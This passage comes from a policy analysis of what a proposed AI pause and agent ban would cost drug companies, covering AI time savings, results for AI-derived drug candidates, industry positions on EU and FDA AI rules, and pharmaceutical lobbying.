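The Sanders-Casar bill addresses both dangers, and that could cause trouble for drug companies. Its pause applies only above 10^25 operations, but its ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, has no such threshold. One of those traits is a capacity to "uplift" weapon design. If uplift means any help at all, the ban could reach a heart-toxicity model that a chemist trained in a day, along with molecule-design programs such as REINVENT and FLOWR. The ban would probably spare nearly all of these systems if uplift means giving someone without training a realistic chance of making a weapon.

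A company's lawyers could also argue that the bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that a toxicity model won't lead to it. A court might accept this, but it might not, because the bill lists weapons design in its own right.

The viruses that Sanders mentioned in August when he asked for a pause show that compute is a poor measure of this danger. The Stanford team designed them with models from the Evo family. The largest of these, Evo 2, used less than a quarter of the compute that would trigger his bill's pause, and none of the three companies he wrote to had built it. Only the bill's precursor ban could prevent such experiments, and if it did, it could also stop drug companies from designing viruses to treat resistant infections.

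Developers can reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from Evo 2's training data. This has little effect on a company designing cancer drugs. But a vaccine maker such as Moderna needs to understand those viruses, so it would want either an unfiltered model or permission to add the missing data itself.

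## What a pause would cost a drug company

By a rough calculation, a two-year halt to training new AI models would cost a large drug company about $130 million, and a two-year ban on agents would cost it about $625 million. Neither loss would threaten such a company, since Deloitte puts the largest firms' average cost of developing a single drug at $2.67 billion. The loss could be much larger if new models would have helped companies pick drugs that work in patients, but nobody has yet shown that they would.

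### How much time AI saves now

Scientists at seven large drug companies told Reuters in November 2026 (in a report republished by Ya Libnan) that AI had sped up early drug development, in some cases by half. Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’* describes a similar claim that AstraZeneca made in its first-quarter results about REINVENT, its molecule-design tool.

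| Company | Work | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Designing, making and testing molecules | About eight cycles of eight weeks | Three cycles of four weeks |
| Novartis | From the start of a project to a candidate | Three years | 18 months to two years |
| AstraZeneca | Identifying molecular structures | Not given | Half the time |
| Sanofi | Choosing a dose of lunsekimig, an asthma drug | A separate study | No study, saving at least a year |

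Novo's cycles used to take 64 weeks in total and now take 12, which saves a year, or 7% to 10% of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a medicine. Most of the saving comes from needing fewer cycles, because three cycles at the old speed would have taken only 24 weeks. Chemists need fewer cycles when predictive tools help them better judge which molecules are worth making. Novo had also announced its partnership with Anthropic only two months earlier, so Claude has probably contributed little so far.

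Novartis's figure is an average across projects, which makes it more useful than one company's best example. Sanofi's covers a single drug, but it's the only one of the four that clearly shows a shorter path through clinical development. Bristol Myers Squibb said it would not have developed one of its candidates for sickle cell anaemia at all without its AI systems.

All these figures come from the companies themselves, which want investors to think they use AI well. None of the companies compared its AI projects with similar ones it ran without AI in the same years, so new laboratory equipment or better management may explain part of the improvement. The highest estimate comes from a survey of 80 industry insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that AI was cutting the time and cost of preclinical work by as much as 70%, but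 that is the best case, and a typical company may save far less.

The savings have not yet made drug development faster overall. Roland reports that the whole process took as long in 2025 as in the slowest year of the past decade. Drugs that finished trials in 2025 predate today's AI, but even if AI found candidates instantly, patients would wait about a decade for them. A successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from phase I to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). ITIF, a think tank, opposes a ban on superintelligence partly because of the technology's medical promise.

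### AI-derived candidates in trials

If AI were producing many more good molecules, more of them should be reaching trials. In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI-derived candidates from 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier, which is growth of about 16% a year. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who worked on the count, told Reuters that he expected a sharp rise within three years. He did not know whether the new drugs would succeed more often, and he did not expect faster approvals, because human trials and regulatory review would still delay them.

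Of the 117 candidates in the earlier count, 60 had completed phase I and only eight had completed phase II. The count comes from Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented at a conference of cancer doctors, and is detailed in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs. Other trackers count more than 173 programmes, because no regulator defines an AI-discovered drug and each tracker uses its own definition.

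The best-known success rates come from an even smaller group. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed phase I and 4 of 10 passed phase II. The phase I result is convincing despite the small sample, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, well above the industry's 47.3% in Chancellor's figures. For phase II, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the true rate could be anywhere from half the industry's rate to more than double it.

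Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from phase II results of this kind. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data company PitchBook saw an improvement when it compared a 40% success rate with an industry average of 29%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average at about 40% and so finds no improvement. Even if PitchBook's average is right, a group of ten ordinary drugs would have at least four successes by luck about a third of the time.

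Roland's newer figures fit the same pattern, with a 75% success rate in phase I and no advantage in phase II. Roland finds them somewhat encouraging, because if AI had merely rushed weak drugs through phase I, more of them than usual should have failed in phase II, and they did not.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual explanation, that AI has improved molecules more than the choice of targets. According to the cancer review, Bender and colleagues raise a less flattering possibility, that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where unexpected problems in phase I are rarer anyway.

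Better results in phase I save less money than better results in phase II would. At Chancellor's success rates, a company has to put about 15 drugs into phase I to get one approval. With a 75% success rate in phase I, it would need only nine or ten, saving about $155 million per approval at CBO's average phase I cost of $28 million per drug. Raising the phase II rate from 28% to 40% is a smaller proportional improvement, but it would save about $265 million because the company would need fewer drugs in both phases.

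Faster laboratory research also doesn't help a company if the drug then fails. Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma said in 2020 that they had finished the early research on DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in under 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. It was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, and the companies abandoned it two years later. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a more recent failure, in which a drug that Verge Genomics had found with AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

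The most promising counterexample is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to find the target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Patients on lower doses did much worse than those on 60 milligrams. In July, Insilico registered a phase III trial with about 320 patients. One small trial can mislead, but a success in phase III would be the best evidence so far that AI can both choose targets and design molecules.

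### What sceptical executives have seen

Vertex, an American drug company, asked about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds. None produced a working drug, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026). Vertex's executive chairman, Jeff Leiden, concluded that AI does not work on its own and called Amodei's forecast that AI would cure most diseases in five to ten years complete nonsense.

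This was a demanding test, since AI can save a chemist months without producing a finished drug. It is also weak evidence about what an agent could do for a chemist who still makes the decisions. Leiden also has a rival approach to promote. *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%* (Leiden, 2026) attributes Vertex's results to making fewer and better bets, which is almost the opposite of using AI to generate more candidates.

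Other executives have been milder. 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, as saying it may be premature to claim AI will cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, Regeneron's chief scientist, said AI would not cut development from 15 years to five. Aliza Apple of Lilly responded to talk of AI curing all disease by telling Reuters, "It would be great for them to cure one". Boshoff of Pfizer expects gradual gains.

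Soriot also tells investors that AI is delivering measurable results throughout AstraZeneca. Both statements can be true, because a company can develop a drug a year faster and still be a long way from curing cancer. Novartis's figures imply a saving of at most 18 months, which would shorten a 15-year process to 13.5 years.

### What a month is worth

A patent normally lasts 20 years from the day the company applies for it. The company has to apply before it knows whether the drug works, so the trials use up much of that time. If the company finishes them a month sooner, it can sell the drug for an extra month before cheap copies arrive. American law gives back part of the time spent on trials and review, up to five years, so the gain is sometimes smaller.

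A month saved before the patent application is worth less than one saved after it. The patent term hasn't started, so the company gets the same number of months of patent-protected sales, only sooner. Much of the time AI saves today probably falls before the application or soon after it.

Suppose a successful drug would earn $50 million in profit every month for 12 years. Losing one of those months would cost $50 million, while postponing all of them by a month would cost about $31 million at the 8.6% cost of capital in Adams's model. The table shows the expected value today of both losses at three stages, adjusted for the drug's chance of approval and the years until launch. It uses Chancellor's success rates and assumes that half of early projects produce a drug that enters trials.

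| Where the company loses a month | Loss if the drug succeeds | Chance of approval | Years to launch | Expected loss today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | $31 million | 3.3% | 12.5 | $0.37 million |
| Start of phase II | $50 million | 14% | 7 | $4 million |
| Start of phase III | $50 million | 50% | 4 | $18 million |

A month in phase III is worth nearly 50 times as much as a month in early discovery, because the drug is far more likely to succeed by then and sales are much closer. AI has saved drug companies time mainly in early discovery, where time is worth the least.

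### A two-year pause at one company

A hypothetical large drug company starts 20 discovery projects a year and has ten drugs in phase III when governments impose a two-year AI pause. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and several are guesses.

**If existing models stay in use**, the company loses only the further savings that new models would have brought. Matt Truppo of Sanofi expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years. For a project that now takes two years, that would save about 5.4 months by the end of the pause, or an average of about 2.7 months across the 40 projects started during the pause. At $0.37 million per project per month, the company loses about $40 million. If better models would also have saved two weeks on each drug in phase III, it loses another $90 million, for a total of $130 million.

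The discovery figure is probably too high for the pause itself, because it assumes that Truppo's whole improvement depends on new frontier models. Sanofi could get much of it from predictive tools, more data, or learning to use current models better. But the pause would also delay later improvements. Truppo thinks AI might halve early discovery times within five years, so projects that started after the pause would be slower too, until AI developers caught up.

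**If a law bans agents as well**, the company also loses savings it already has. Suppose agents account for three of the 12 months that AI saves in early discovery, and predictive tools for the other nine. Suppose that without agents, each drug in phase III takes two months longer because people have to draft the documents and manage the data by hand. Suppose also that agents save 5,000 employees two hours of work a week each, and that the company pays $100 an hour for people to do that work instead.

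| Loss over two years | Existing models stay in use | Agents banned |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements that new models would have brought | $130 million | $130 million |
| Slower early discovery | – | $45 million |
| Slower phase III trials | – | $360 million |
| Extra staff | – | $90 million |
| Total | $130 million | $625 million |

More than half of the larger total comes from the two-month delay in phase III, and no company has published evidence of how much time agents save there. The total would fall to $265 million if they save none and rise to about $1.3 billion if they save six months. A drug company deciding how hard to fight a ban on agents should therefore measure how they affect its trials before it considers how they affect its chemists' work.

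Neither total includes gains from a higher success rate for drugs, where Shaywitz and colleagues found the most to gain. Suppose ten of the company's drugs enter phase II during the pause, and better models would have raised each drug's chance of passing that phase from 28% to 31%. After paying for the extra phase III trials, the company would have gained about $320 million, more than double its other losses from a halt to training combined.

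It is unclear whether general models can bring about even that small improvement. Shaywitz cites Daphne Koller, the founder of insitro, who warns that AI may mostly help companies produce failures faster if they don't understand the disease. Koller's remedy is to measure more human biology, which companies could keep doing during a pause. An executive who expected AI to solve the problem without such measurements would expect a pause to cost far more.

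### If Chinese competitors keep their AI

An American pause might bind Anthropic and OpenAI but leave Chinese AI developers free to continue. Novo Nordisk would suffer as much as Bristol Myers Squibb, since both rent American models, while Chinese biotechs could rent Chinese models that kept improving.

These biotechs are already serious competitors. Roland reports a record number of drug deals with links to China in 2025. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that rentosertib's 71-patient trial took place at 21 Chinese hospitals and clinics. Competitors also often pursue the same targets. Koller found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. When a target is that crowded, a delay of a few months can put a company behind its rivals.

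The imaginary company's loss depends on how often Chinese competitors overtake its drugs. Suppose they overtook one in 20 of the drugs from its 40 projects that would have won approval, and each overtaken drug earned 30% less as a result. The expected loss would be worth about $33 million today, nearly as much as the $40 million loss from slower discovery. A ban on agents would cost more, because a competitor could also get through its trials sooner.

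A large drug company could avoid some of this loss by buying the Chinese drug. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* argues that AI and the rise of China are making discovered drugs less scarce, which would favour companies that are good at developing them. Formation Bio develops drugs itself and so has an interest in this argument, but it would also apply to Pfizer or Novartis. The price may rise, however. Executives at multinational companies say that Chinese biotechs are gaining leverage in deals, according to BioWorld. American biotechs could not protect themselves by buying Chinese drugs, because they make their money by selling discoveries to the same buyers. They would have more reason than Pfizer to oppose a pause that did not apply to China.

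### What patients would lose

A delay that has little effect on a drug company could do patients great harm. Suppose one of the 40 projects is for a drug that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year from a disease with no other treatment. If the drug worked and the halt to training delayed it by 2.7 months, about 2,250 more people would die. The project has a 3.3% chance of success, so the expected number of additional deaths is about 75, while the company's expected loss is $1 million.

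Few projects could save that many lives, but the gap would remain for less important drugs. The company discounts profits that are more than a decade away, and it counts only what patients and insurers will pay. A treatment for a rare childhood disease may therefore add almost nothing to its estimate of what a pause would cost, even though a year's delay could decide whether a child is treated in time.

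A drug company would sometimes lose more from a pause than patients would. If a Chinese competitor reached the market first with an equally good drug, patients would get their treatment on time and the American company would lose sales. If a company launched a drug late but its patent still expired on the original date, the company would lose months of protected sales, while patients would get cheap copies no later than before. If 50 other drugs were in development for the same target, patients might not notice one drug's delay.

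A drug company could therefore truthfully tell Congress that a halt to training would cost it little, even though patients with an untreatable disease could have good reason to oppose one. Its testimony would be more useful if it also covered how many months a halt would delay each of its drugs and whether those patients had any alternative.

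## What the industry has asked of AI regulators

Drug companies' trade associations have made similar requests to regulators in Europe and the United States. The associations want medicines regulators to supervise AI in drug development, ask for more evidence where a mistake could harm patients, and leave early research alone. These requests concern how drug companies use AI, not whether governments should let AI developers train more capable models.

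### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in every industry and sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. It has two exemptions for research, which the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question*. Article 2(6) exempts AI that is "specifically developed" for scientific research and development and used only for that purpose. Article 2(8) exempts work on an AI system before it is sold or put to use, except for tests in real-world conditions.

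According to Inside Privacy's *EFPIA Issues Statement on Application of the AI Act*, EFPIA claimed the exemption for its members on 22 April 2024, reasoning that AI tools for developing medicines qualify because companies use them only for research and development. But Article 2(6) also requires that the tool was built specifically for research. A heart-toxicity model that a company's own chemists trained would meet both conditions. Claude probably wouldn't, even if a scientist used it only in the laboratory, because Anthropic developed it for general use. Claude Science is a harder case because Anthropic designed the workspace for researchers, but it runs on the general model. Read this way, the exemption separates predictive tools from general agents roughly as a carve-out from a pause might.

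It is also unclear how much of drug development counts as scientific research. In 2025, Pinsent Masons found the official position unclear, although EFPIA's own view was clear. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that companies and others have asked for more detail on how the exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. The European Commission planned to issue guidance on the Act's high-risk rules in 2026.

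Nineteen months after claiming the exemption, EFPIA was still asking regulators to clarify it. Its *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025) draws on interviews with executives and technical experts at large drug companies. It describes how one company used AI to study images of tumour tissue from a phase II trial. The analysis used existing samples and couldn't affect anyone's treatment, yet the report says only that such work "appears to fall" under the exemption and asks for binding guidance. If companies are unsure about a case this easy, they can't be confident about an AI system that helps run a trial.

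EFPIA also makes a more ambitious request: it wants the exemption to let companies use AI products in trials before the products have a CE mark, the certification they need for sale in Europe. According to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*, official EU guidance on AI in medical devices confirms that the exemption for development work does not cover real-world testing, which has its own rules. A company testing a new AI diagnostic on trial patients would probably have to follow those rules.

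The exemption matters little for most other tools. EFPIA's fallback argument is that most AI in medicines research would not be high-risk even without it. The strict rules cover AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. A program that designs molecules falls into neither group. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that in May 2026 EU negotiators also agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Under the same deal, the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own safety law. Medical devices also have their own law but did not get this exemption, so drug companies can't assume that lawmakers will exempt them just because they are already regulated.

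The exemption would also not keep a rented model available, because AI developers have had to follow separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. If regulators used such rules to make Anthropic withdraw Claude from Europe, an exemption for Novo Nordisk's research tools would not restore access to it.

### Who should supervise AI in drug development

In a fuller position paper from October 2024, EFPIA (2024) asked for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, to oversee AI in drug development, arguing that no other European authority has deep knowledge of how companies research medicines. It also asked regulators to rely on existing medicines law, explain how they judge risk, protect companies' secrets and align their rules with those of other countries. EFPIA has since resubmitted the paper as input to the EU's planned Biotech Act, so it presumably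 still holds these views.

EFPIA also thinks the EMA should oversee AI only where it could affect the agency's decisions or its assessment of a medicine's benefits and risks. (The paper mistakenly says the reverse, that the EMA should oversee only AI with no such effect, but the rest of the text makes the meaning clear.) No regulator would then supervise a model used to find drug targets as an AI system, because it would be exempt from the AI Act as research and too far from patients to fall within the EMA's remit.

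EFPIA defends exempting drug discovery by quoting the EMA's view that AI used there can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance harms only the developer. BIO similarly describes the risks as mainly commercial, since a wrong prediction wastes a company's time and money. This is a good argument when the risk is a failed molecule, but it doesn't work for a biology model that could help someone design a dangerous virus, because the harm would come from the model working well. Anyone drafting an AI pause with weapons in mind would therefore have reason to reject a blanket exemption for discovery.

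EFPIA also considers it disproportionate for regulators, including the EMA, to require a model's architecture, training data and testing logs as part of an application. Some of this could expose trade secrets or patients' data, and a drug company may have no right to share material that an outside AI supplier owns. EFPIA accepts that companies may have to explain their scientific reasoning and give enough technical detail for an assessment. Since the industry resists sharing this much with a regulator it trusts, it would resist the inspections of code and data in MIRI's draft agreement even more.

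Drug developers don't always welcome the medicines regulator's AI rules, either. *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the Finnish life-science consortium LifeFactFuture, opposed "black and white categorical bans" in draft European rules on AI. The consortium warned that the rules would put European companies at a disadvantage against American ones. LifeFactFuture isn't a trade association, and its statement is only weak evidence of what large drug companies think. But the statement suggests that companies could turn against the EMA if it banned kinds of AI outright, as an AI pause would.

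### What PhRMA and BIO asked of the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given drug companies much of what they wanted before they commented. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, excludes AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for internal work, such as drafting an application, as long as that use doesn't affect patients' safety, the quality of the drug or the reliability of a study.

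For everything else, the FDA proposed that companies supply more evidence for riskier uses. The risk depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Sanofi's use of AI to choose a dose of its asthma drug without a separate study would probably count as risky on both measures, because the model replaced other evidence and a wrong dose could harm patients. A model that flags spelling mistakes in the trial report would be low-risk on both.

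PhRMA agreed with the exclusions but also asked the FDA to say explicitly that the excluded models are outside its authority, according to *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The FDA can revise guidance at any time, but it would be more awkward for it to start regulating these models after saying it had no power to. BIO was more concerned about paperwork and asked the FDA to state that companies needn't submit a plan or a report on models that carry little or no risk.

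BIO set out its views at greater length in a white paper, which the Republican majority entered into a House hearing record in September 2025 (Subcommittee on Health, *Documents for the Record*, 2025). BIO sees "no reason" for the FDA to oversee AI in pure research, and says applications that companies prepare with AI should go through the same review as any others. It also accepts that AI becomes riskier as it gets closer to patients. BIO considers AI riskiest when it helps decide whether a drug caused an improvement, for example by choosing a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for a benefit like longer life. It wants companies and regulators to agree before a trial starts on how they will analyse such data.

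The white paper also covers large language models, the kind of general model behind Claude and ChatGPT. BIO warns that they can produce convincing but false answers and says that companies can manage this by having people check the output. It argues that health authorities should not regulate the models' use in drug development as long as the models don't affect regulatory decisions or how regulators weigh a medicine's risks and benefits. BIO has already asked for leniency for general models as well as predictive tools, so it is less likely to accept a bargain that protects only the predictive tools.

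BIO's reason for this request may be the best clue to how it would react to a pause. It wants "all regulators, including the health authorities" to regulate particular uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. A halt to training would restrict a model before anyone has decided what to use it for, so BIO's principle, applied consistently, would count against a pause. But the principle appears in one paragraph of a paper about the FDA, and BIO may not have had a training ban in mind.

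The paper may also be out of date. BIO probably wrote much of it in 2024. One footnote has an access date from May of that year, and the paper asks the FDA to draft a framework for judging AI's credibility, which the agency had already proposed in January 2025. BIO's members could do far less with general agents in 2024 than they can now.

In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, these cover evidence from laboratory and animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs on sale. The list again omits discovery. Because both regulators take this approach, drug companies have a good deal to lose if a new AI authority takes over.

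### The FDA's 2026 pilot

In April 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot programme to test AI in early trials. It wanted to find out whether AI could help monitor safety, choose doses and decide sooner whether to keep developing a drug. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals replied.

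PhRMA was optimistic. It wanted the FDA to judge each AI system by its purpose and risk, and to try out common uses in several areas of medicine so that the lessons would apply widely. It also asked how the FDA would protect trade secrets and wanted a promise that taking part would not delay companies' regular meetings with the agency.

PhRMA also asked for rules on the FDA's own use of AI. The FDA had suggested that it might use AI in the pilot, and PhRMA called for "symmetric expectations", meaning that the agency should hold its own AI to the standards it sets for companies. FDA staff would have to document why they trusted a system, control changes to it and review its output before it influenced a decision. Drug companies have a lot at stake, since an error by the FDA's AI could delay or prevent the approval of a drug that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to test.

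BIO was less sure about the project as a whole. It couldn't tell whether the FDA mainly wanted to promote AI or to see trial data in real time, and it said there might be ways to share data quickly without AI. It asked whether the agency expected raw hospital records or data that companies had already checked. It warned that companies might stay away if they couldn't understand the AI methods or didn't know what would count as success. PhRMA also wanted the FDA to explain how real-time trials fitted into its plans.

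In these comments, the associations don't always ask for less regulation. Companies often ask for more detailed instructions, because a drug can take ten years to test and they don't want to learn at the end that the regulator rejects their methods. They are more flexible about the form these instructions take. BIO prefers published questions and answers to formal guidance, and EFPIA also likes formats that regulators can update quickly. But in its report, EFPIA asks for binding guidance on the research exemption. The associations seem to want rules that can adapt, except where they define what is exempt.

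### Where the associations differ

| Issue | EFPIA | PhRMA | BIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | The EMA, not the AI Act's authorities | The FDA | The FDA, within its existing authority |
| Early research | Exempt from the AI Act and outside the EMA's remit | FDA to declare low-impact models outside its authority | No FDA oversight |
| Rules scaled to risk | Yes | Yes, and adjusted for how independently the AI works | Yes, with no paperwork for the lowest risks |
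| Trade secrets | No routine disclosure of architecture or training data | Clear protection in the FDA pilot | FDA to find ways to see suppliers' information while protecting it |

Most of these differences come from the laws the associations face. EFPIA faces a general AI law, so it argues about which authority is in charge and what the law exempts. PhRMA and BIO mostly deal with a single regulator that already wants to stay out of drug discovery, so they try to make sure it does. If Congress passed a general AI law, the American associations would probably make arguments similar to EFPIA's.

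EFPIA made those arguments after the AI Act's text was final, so they show how the industry tries to fit into a general AI law rather than how it would fight one. None of EFPIA's six recommendations endorses the Act or asks for its repeal. The claim to an exemption is not evidence of support for the rest of the Act, because a company that opposed the law would also claim the exemption.

### Responses to the White House

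The White House asked the public in early 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain. The plan was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI and remove unnecessary burdens on companies, so the consultation was a natural place to comment on frontier AI. The government published 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *90 FR 17835*. If PhRMA or BIO sent one, it seems to have attracted little attention.

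Other lobbies have been more outspoken. ACRO, which represents companies that run clinical trials, used its response to a separate White House request about AI regulation in 2025 to comment on the FDA's draft guidance (*White House OSTP RFI on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The National Association of Manufacturers, which lobbies for manufacturing in general, told the White House that it endorsed President Trump's goal of AI dominance, according to NAM's *Pharma Embraces AI*. In the House hearing record, the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, agreed "completely" with Trump's call for industries to try AI first, while BIO's paper is about how the FDA should do its job.

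In December 2025, BIO (2025) also complained to the White House about unpredictable policy, in response to a request for ideas on speeding up American science. According to a summary by the Michigan trade group MichBio, *BIO Call for Predictable, Pro-innovation Federal Policy in Response to OSTP RFI*, BIO is concerned that uncertain policy, more than scientific risk, is becoming a major barrier to investment. The letter was not about AI rules, but the complaint would apply to the Sanders-Casar pause because it is open-ended, so BIO might object less to a pause with a fixed end date.

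### What these requests predict about a pause

The requests are weak evidence of whether drug companies would support a pause, oppose it or take no position, because almost any regulated industry would prefer a regulator it knows and lighter rules for its less risky work.

These requests are a better guide to the kind of exemption the industry would ask for. It would probably define the exemption by what a company does with an AI system and want a medicines regulator, not a new Department of AI, to decide what qualifies. This might be awkward for PhRMA, because somebody would have to certify that a system was really for drug discovery. The FDA would be the obvious choice, but PhRMA has asked it to declare that such models are outside its authority.

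The industry would probably also argue that its AI should be spared because people supervise it. One case study in EFPIA's 2025 report recommends separating high-risk autonomous AI from the lower-risk, human-supervised tools that drug companies typically use. PhRMA has asked the FDA to consider how independently a model works, and BIO has asked how the agency will distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides alone. By this standard, Enveda's use of Claude to check manufacturing records would qualify for lighter treatment because people judge every problem it flags, but an agent that ran a laboratory overnight might not.

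Such an exemption would be broader than one for predictive tools and would suit companies such as Bristol Myers Squibb. It would also be harder to defend to people who fear losing control of AI. They would want to know whether the reviewer could catch the mistakes of an agent that had produced 35,000 molecule designs in a month.

A halt to training would be a new problem for the associations, because an exemption based on how AI is used would not give their members new models to rent. Asking lawmakers to let an AI developer train a new model for medicine would be a much bigger request than asking the FDA not to regulate AI in drug discovery. The industry's views on safety rules for biology models and synthetic DNA sales would be a better guide to how it might respond to a pause, because those rules can also restrict what a company may build or buy before it has a medicine for regulators to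 assess.

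## How the industry lobbies when rules threaten its business

PhRMA spent $38.2 million on lobbying the US government in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million from the start of 2024 to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The drug industry could therefore lobby heavily against an AI pause if it wanted to. Its record suggests that it lobbies hardest over drug prices and often stays quiet about less direct threats.

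### What drug companies spend

The table's figures for the drug industry come from *Drug companies involved in TrumpRx boosted lobbying by 23% ahead of program’s launch* (2026), a syndicated story that KNSI ran from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. The figures for the two AI developers come from the German technology site Golem (2026).

| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
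| PhRMA | 2025 | $38.2 million |
| Roche, including Genentech | 2025 | $11.4 million |
| Eli Lilly | 2025 | $11.2 million |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | 2025 | Over $10 million |
| Novo Nordisk | 2025 | $7.2 million |
| AstraZeneca | 2025 | $5.8 million |
| BIO | 2025 | $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.2 million |

PhRMA's total was a record. It had spent $31 million in 2024 and $27 million in 2023 (Axios, 2025). It spent another $12.2 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026). AI developers' lobbying spending is growing faster, from a much lower base. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. At that rate, it would spend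 about $7 million in 2026, roughly what Novo Nordisk spent in 2025. The largest technology companies can match any drug company's spending. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

These totals leave out campaign donations, which have been large on the AI side, and they don't show how much an organisation spent on each issue or which side it took.

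Drug companies also use well-connected lobbyists. The 17 companies that KNSI examined hired 526 in 2025, more than 60% of whom had worked in government. Three lobbying firms close to the White House took in nearly $11.7 million from drug companies that year, up from $2.2 million in 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026).

Biotechs have much less influence. Spending by BIO, their trade association, has fallen by nearly 58% in four years, and Pfizer, AbbVie and GSK have left the group. Small biotechs could lose the most from limits on general agents, but BIO now spends about a seventh as much as PhRMA.

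### What PhRMA lobbies about

*Solutions for a Healthier America* (2025), the agenda of the trade association PhRMA, calls for limits on government price-setting, protection for patents and changes to two arrangements that reduce what drug companies earn. One is the 340B programme, which makes drug companies sell medicines at steep discounts to hospitals and clinics that treat many poor patients. The other is the way pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate drug prices for insurers and help decide which medicines insurers cover, work. The agenda presents AI as a tool the FDA should use to review medicines faster.

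PhRMA's priorities have changed little since then. In May 2026, it launched an advertising campaign against 340B that cost at least $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Launches Seven-Figure Ad Aimed at US Drug Discount Program* (2026). In November, it again criticised pharmacy benefit managers in *State scrutiny of PBMs is far from over* (2026).

PhRMA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March lists "Artificial intelligence policy issues" among about 50 health topics, and "AI patent policy issues" among its patent topics. It names dozens of bills on prices, patents and other matters, but none on frontier AI. It also doesn't list the data-centre moratorium that Sanders introduced in March. The Sanders-Casar bill came too late to be included.

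The number of PhRMA lobbyists who report working on AI may overstate how much the group lobbies on it. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 30 PhRMA lobbyists reported working on AI issues in 2025, compared with 28 for Nvidia and 63 for Microsoft. A lobbyist counts if AI is anywhere on the list of topics. In PhRMA's report for early 2026, the same 22 people cover all the health topics, from vaccines to drug shortages, so any of them may have spent very little time on AI.

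Eric Cantor, a former Republican majority leader of the House of Representatives, replaced Stephen Ubl as PhRMA's chief executive on 9 November. The work that pharmaphorum's *PhRMA hires ex-House Majority Leader Eric Cantor as its CEO* (2026) describes for him all concerns drug prices. His appointment gives little indication of PhRMA's view of AI, though a former Republican leader would be an unlikely ally for Sanders.

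### Fighting price controls

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, negotiate the prices of some of the medicines it spends most on. Negotiated prices can take effect nine years after approval for most pills and 13 years after approval for biologics, which are made from living cells. A company that refuses to take part faces a tax of up to 1,900% of a drug's daily revenue, according to the law firm Mintz, unless it withdraws all its medicines from Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

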